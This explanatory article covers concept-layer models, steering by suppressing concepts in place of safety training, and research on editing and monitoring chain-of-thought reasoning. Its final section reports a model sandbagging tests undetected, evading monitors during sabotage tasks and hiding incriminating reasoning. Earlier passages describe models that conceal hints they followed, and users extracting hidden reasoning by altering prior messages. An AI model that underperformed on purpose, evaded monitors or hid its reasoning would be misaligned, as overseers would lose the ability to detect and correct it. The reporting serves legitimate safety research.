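Guide Labs measured how much the concept layer increases loss by training small models with and without it. These included both diffusion models and autoregressive models, the usual kind, which generate text from left to right. The company describes the increase as small and fixed, and says it doesn't grow with scale.

The fitted curves don't quite describe a fixed offset. For a tenfold increase in computing, they imply these reductions in loss:

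| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

The models with concepts started with a higher loss but improved faster, so the gap narrowed over the range tested. Guide Labs attributes this to the fixed list of concepts, which is too large for very small models. The concept layer makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling-8B. If the curves continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others, but Guide Labs doesn't claim this.

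The tests support the claim that the performance lost by adding a concept layer doesn't grow with model size, at least for small models. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these, and there is no version of it without the concept layer to compare it with. Its final loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 Guide Labs had predicted from the small models.

The company also compares Steerling-8B with other open models on seven benchmarks. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing, and Steerling-8B's average score is about 10% below their average. The last two columns separate GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from the other six benchmarks.

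| Model | Training compute | All seven | GSM8K | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its lead on GSM8K. Guide Labs had added mathematical text to the second training run after a weak result on that benchmark, and the score rose from 14.0 to 44.4. On the other six benchmarks, Steerling-8B has the lowest average in the table. LLaDA, the most similar peer because it is also a diffusion model, scored ten points higher overall with about twice the compute.

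These differences can't be attributed to the concept layer, because the models also had different training data and methods. The results do show that a model with a concept layer can be useful at this size. The scaling tests are better evidence of how much the layer reduces performance, because they change only that part of the design.

### Suppression in place of safety training

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) proposes using the concepts to make a model safe after training. A developer identifies which concepts contributed to a harmful answer and suppresses them. The developer can also record the concept values behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" and impose them on the model when it receives a harmful request. In one example, this made the model refuse to list household materials for making an explosive device.

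Guide Labs tested both methods together on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Steerling-8B gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts without intervention and to 29% with it. The company says this had a larger effect than training a LLaMA model on 10,000 corrective examples.

The drop is substantial for a model without safety training, but it doesn't show that suppression can replace that training. Harmful answers to 29% of such requests would be far too many for a public chatbot. The comparison also involves two different models, so the difference in results could come from the models rather than the methods. A fairer test would be to train Steerling-8B on the same 10,000 examples and compare the result with suppression.

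The rate of harmful answers is also an incomplete measure of success, because a model that imposed the refusal pattern on every request would reduce the rate to zero and be useless. Guide Labs doesn't report how often its intervention made the model refuse harmless requests, a side effect that appeared when researchers strengthened refusals in Phi-3 Mini. The intervention needs some way to decide when to impose the pattern, and that decision can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones.

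Suppressing a topic to prevent harm could also spoil safe answers. For example, a question about building a bomb and a question about disposing safely of old fireworks both involve explosives. The harmful intention may be spread over unknown concepts that a developer wouldn't recognize. The list of known concepts can also lack the one needed because Atlas never formed a suitable group.

The method avoids the wait for retraining. If a released model starts giving dangerous answers on a particular subject, its developer could suppress the corresponding concept within minutes while preparing a more thorough correction. The method still requires labelling, but Atlas labels the 11 billion passages before training.

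The same control can also make the model less safe, because anyone can download Steerling-8B and run it without the suppression, or strengthen a dangerous concept. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can prevent this by withholding those controls from users, though people might still find prompts that get around the suppression. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method.

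The tool finds training passages that resemble an answer. The March post also claims that this traces harmful answers to the documents that shaped them, but as the June report acknowledges, resemblance doesn't show that a passage caused the answer. Deleting those passages and retraining might therefore not stop the harmful answers. Developers can still use the tool to start looking for dangerous material in the training text.

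## Reasoning models whose written reasoning can be edited

Steerling-8B may have no named concept for whether to advise a tenant to sue or settle, but a reasoning model may write that choice down. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, produce a long text called a chain of thought before they answer. A user who could change "the tenant should sue" to "the tenant should settle" in that text might get different advice.

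The chain of thought can serve as z in the formula for the train lever, because it is part of neither the question x nor the answer y. Each value of z is then a text, and one network serves as both the hook network and the prediction network. The formula's sum over all these texts is impossible to compute, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 possible texts of just ten tokens. The model instead writes one text and answers from that.

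*Project Ariadne*, a 2026 framework for checking the reasoning of AI agents, gives a notation for overwriting a step. Suppose the reasoning has steps s_1 to s_n, and a user replaces step k with s′_k. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), the model then writes the later steps again, and the new answer is

a* = f(x, s_1, …, s_{k−1}, s′_k, s*_{k+1}, …, s*_n)

where the asterisks mark what the model wrote after the edit.

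Designers need no concept labels or extra layer to make written reasoning editable, and anyone who can read the text can propose a change to it. But the model still receives the question when it answers, so information from the question can reach the answer without passing through the edited text. Later reasoning steps can also undo the edit, and the activations may contain information that the text doesn't.

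### A tree of editable thoughts

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a prototype that lets people edit the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The raw text is long and poorly organized, so Hippo uses GPT-4o to divide it into topics and subtopics, which it displays as a tree. Users can edit, delete or regenerate any part and add new ones. When they finish, Hippo puts the edited text back between the markers that enclose R1's reasoning, and R1 writes an answer from it.

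GPT-4o also identifies places where the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as a holiday budget. Hippo pauses there and prompts the user for that information. An early version paused at every part of the tree, which required too much of the user's attention.

Sixteen regular chatbot users tried Hippo and a baseline that showed the reasoning as plain text, and they could edit the reasoning in both. They asked about personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when parents with cognitive decline mismanage their money. The table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

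| Question | Baseline | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Helpful layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
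| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

Participants felt more in control with Hippo, although both versions allowed editing. I would not rely on the confidence result, because a p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence in a study that asks nine questions.

Hippo's questions may have mattered more than its editing buttons. All the participants answered questions, but they rarely edited anything unprompted. In the baseline, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions. One participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." However, another participant took frequent requests for confirmation as a sign that the model wasn't very good.

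The study doesn't show how much the edits changed the answers. One participant told Hippo that a friend tended to "gaslight", and the answer included advice for that case, but Pang and colleagues did not test such effects systematically. Hippo highlights connections between the answer and the tree, but GPT-4o finds these by comparing meanings, so they don't show which parts of the tree caused a given sentence in the answer.

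Seven participants read Hippo's answers more cautiously than the baseline's, and seven read them less cautiously. One of the less cautious participants said they trusted the answer to reflect their feedback, but that trust would be misplaced if the model ignored an edit.

Two further research projects deal with interfaces for this purpose. *Vis-CoT* (2025) is a framework that lets people intervene in the reasoning, while *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) focuses on diagnosing its errors.

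### Plans and checklists

Some products let users revise a plan instead of the model's chain of thought. Deep Research, which Google added to its Gemini chatbot in December 2024, showed users a research plan they could change or approve before it started searching. In plan mode, Claude Code proposes changes to a program and waits for approval. A plan is shorter than a chain of thought, and a company can show it without revealing the reasoning behind it.

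A revised plan helps only if the model follows it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test, using checklists, rubrics and similar structures that models fill in before answering. In its tasks, a fixed rule turns the structure into the answer. Suppose a rubric awards 3, 2 and 1 points for three items, and the model marks only the first two as true, giving a grade of 5. If a teacher changes the second item to false, the grade should fall to 3, and a model that still returns 5 has ignored the edit.

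On three of the four tasks, answers matched the structure both before and after an edit about 18 to 23 percentage points less often than they matched it before the edit. Qwen3-235B, the biggest of the 12 models tested, had the largest drop when predicting what a short program returns. Its answer matched its record of the program's steps in 74% of cases, but matched both the original record and the edited one in only 16%. The model could work out the answer directly from the program. With the rubrics, where the model has to add up the items, the strongest models lost only 6 to 13 points.

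Models generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for users, who would mostly be making corrections. Part of the difference may be because the researchers could test corrections only where the model had made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder.

Stronger instructions helped only a little. The problem largely disappeared when the model passed the structure to an external tool that computed the answer. The tool receives only the structure, so this closes the side channel, as a strict concept bottleneck does. But Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so these results don't cover long chains of thought.

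### Following an edit and repairing it

The basic test for a chain of thought is to alter or remove a step, let the model continue, and compare the answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried it on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, before the current reasoning models existed. One question states that 30% of an invented people own a television, and that 24% of those owners have at least four. What share of the whole population has at least four? The model reasoned

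0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072 = 7.2%

and chose 7.2% from the list of answers. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%. The model continued with

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 = 6%

so it followed the edit. As 6% wasn't on the list, it chose 4.67% (7.2% would have been slightly closer).

A model could also repair the mistake silently. Its reasoning would still contain the 20%, but it would answer 7.2% because the question gives the correct figure. A reader would see a right answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning above it. In an open repair, the model would write that the figure in the question is 24% and then calculate 7.2%. Both repairs protect against a user's slip, but an open repair also shows the user that the edit had no effect on the answer.

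Lanham and colleagues found that how much a model's answers depended on its written reasoning varied widely by task. Removing the reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of algebra problems, but on fewer than 10% of questions in each of three science tests. The model answered at least 82% of the questions in each science test correctly without reasoning, so reasoning was rarely necessary. On most of the tasks studied, larger models depended less on their reasoning.

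For current reasoning models, the broadest test is by Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*. They had o3 write plausible but flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems, inserted it at the start of the reasoning of 12 open models, and let the models continue. They counted a case as faithful if it met two conditions:

- The reasoning and the answer agreed, both with and without the insertion, or the model openly explained why it had changed direction.
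- The insertion changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. The share of faithful cases was 70% for legal questions, 28% for mathematics and 24% for code. Across models, the share ranged from 73% for Qwen3-32B to 26% for Magistral-Small, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 27.5%. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers lowered the faithful share from 60% to 46% and from 61% to 51%.

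A model can fail the second condition without hiding anything. If it spots the planted flaw, says so and returns to its original answer, it fails because nothing has changed. The 49.7% therefore doesn't mean that models hid something in half the cases. In mathematics and code, nothing changed in over half of the failures. In some of these, the model may have openly corrected the flaw, which a user would welcome.

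### Changing the words or the activations

Editing a word changes both the text the model can reread and the activations computed from it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, separated these two effects. They had small Qwen3 models look up chains of invented facts (such as "the r of X is Y") and write down each intermediate result. For every step, they prepared an alternative result and worked out which final answer it should lead to.

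One test replaced the written result with a different one. The other left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at that point with those from a run that had produced the different result. For Qwen3-4B, the text edit led to the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and the activation edit in 76.9%. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 67.6% and 54.8%. The smaller model's rate for activation edits fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

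Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model's own reasoning determines its answers. Part of the gap between text and activation edits may come from the activation edit itself, which reached only 83% even when they applied it to the original fact in the prompt. The text edit is the relevant test for someone who wants to control the answer, and 88.2% is a good result, but the tasks were artificial and every reasoning step was necessary to reach the answer.

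Ordinary written reasoning is often redundant. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing or removing a single step rarely mattered, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also reports considerable redundancy, though from only ten questions. A user who deletes one mention of an unwanted assumption may therefore have to find and delete several more.

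The model may also have settled on its answer before the step that the user edits. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) identifies steps that seem to come after that point. Cutting the reasoning off at those steps preserved or improved the answer more often than cutting it off at comparable steps elsewhere. Similarly, rewriting the stated reasons of driving models changed their planned paths only slightly.

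Most of these tests insert a mistake that the model can check against the question. Hippo's users mainly added facts about their own lives that weren't in the question. A model can't use the question to correct such additions, so it may follow them more readily than the tests suggest.

A model that follows an edit to its reasoning may not disclose it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers placed hints at the start of a model's reasoning, and the model continued as if it had written them. When the answer changed to fit the hint, the researchers asked the model why, and models tended not to mention the hint. Anyone who can edit the reasoning could therefore influence an answer without the reader finding out.

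### What companies let users see

Users can edit the full reasoning of models they run themselves, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that the company doesn't offer the raw reasoning of models on its own servers. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary.

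Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that no setting now returns the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, but newer models return an empty field by default. A different model writes the summary and Claude never receives it, so editing the summary would not overwrite z. Developers receive the full reasoning as an encrypted copy and send that copy back. The system ignores any text they write into the empty field.

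The main reason is to prevent distillation, which here means training a rival model on another model's output without permission. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that a copied model can gain abilities without the original's safeguards. The company also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its models. People had found they could get Claude to print its encrypted reasoning by changing earlier parts of the conversation. On models such as Claude Opus 5.5, accounts created since 31 August 2026 get an error if they alter the messages, tools or instructions that came before the reasoning, unless they have the system drop the reasoning.

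These protections also make outside testing harder. Han and colleagues could not insert text into the reasoning of GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they presented it as an earlier turn of the conversation. GPT-5.1 often criticized the text as if it were someone else's argument. Their scores, 13% for GPT-5.1 and 87% for Claude, therefore can't be compared with those of the open models.

### How informative GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is

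Even when users can't see a model's reasoning, the company can check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that such checks had become harder with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the score for such control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

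When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

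The decline also appeared outside those tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card on lower scores in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and The Stack quotes the card's description of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. These evaluations measure what a monitor can learn from the text, not whether editing it would change the answer. But users can't correct a consideration in the text if it never appears there.

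Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, to the point where models no longer reason in readable text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.
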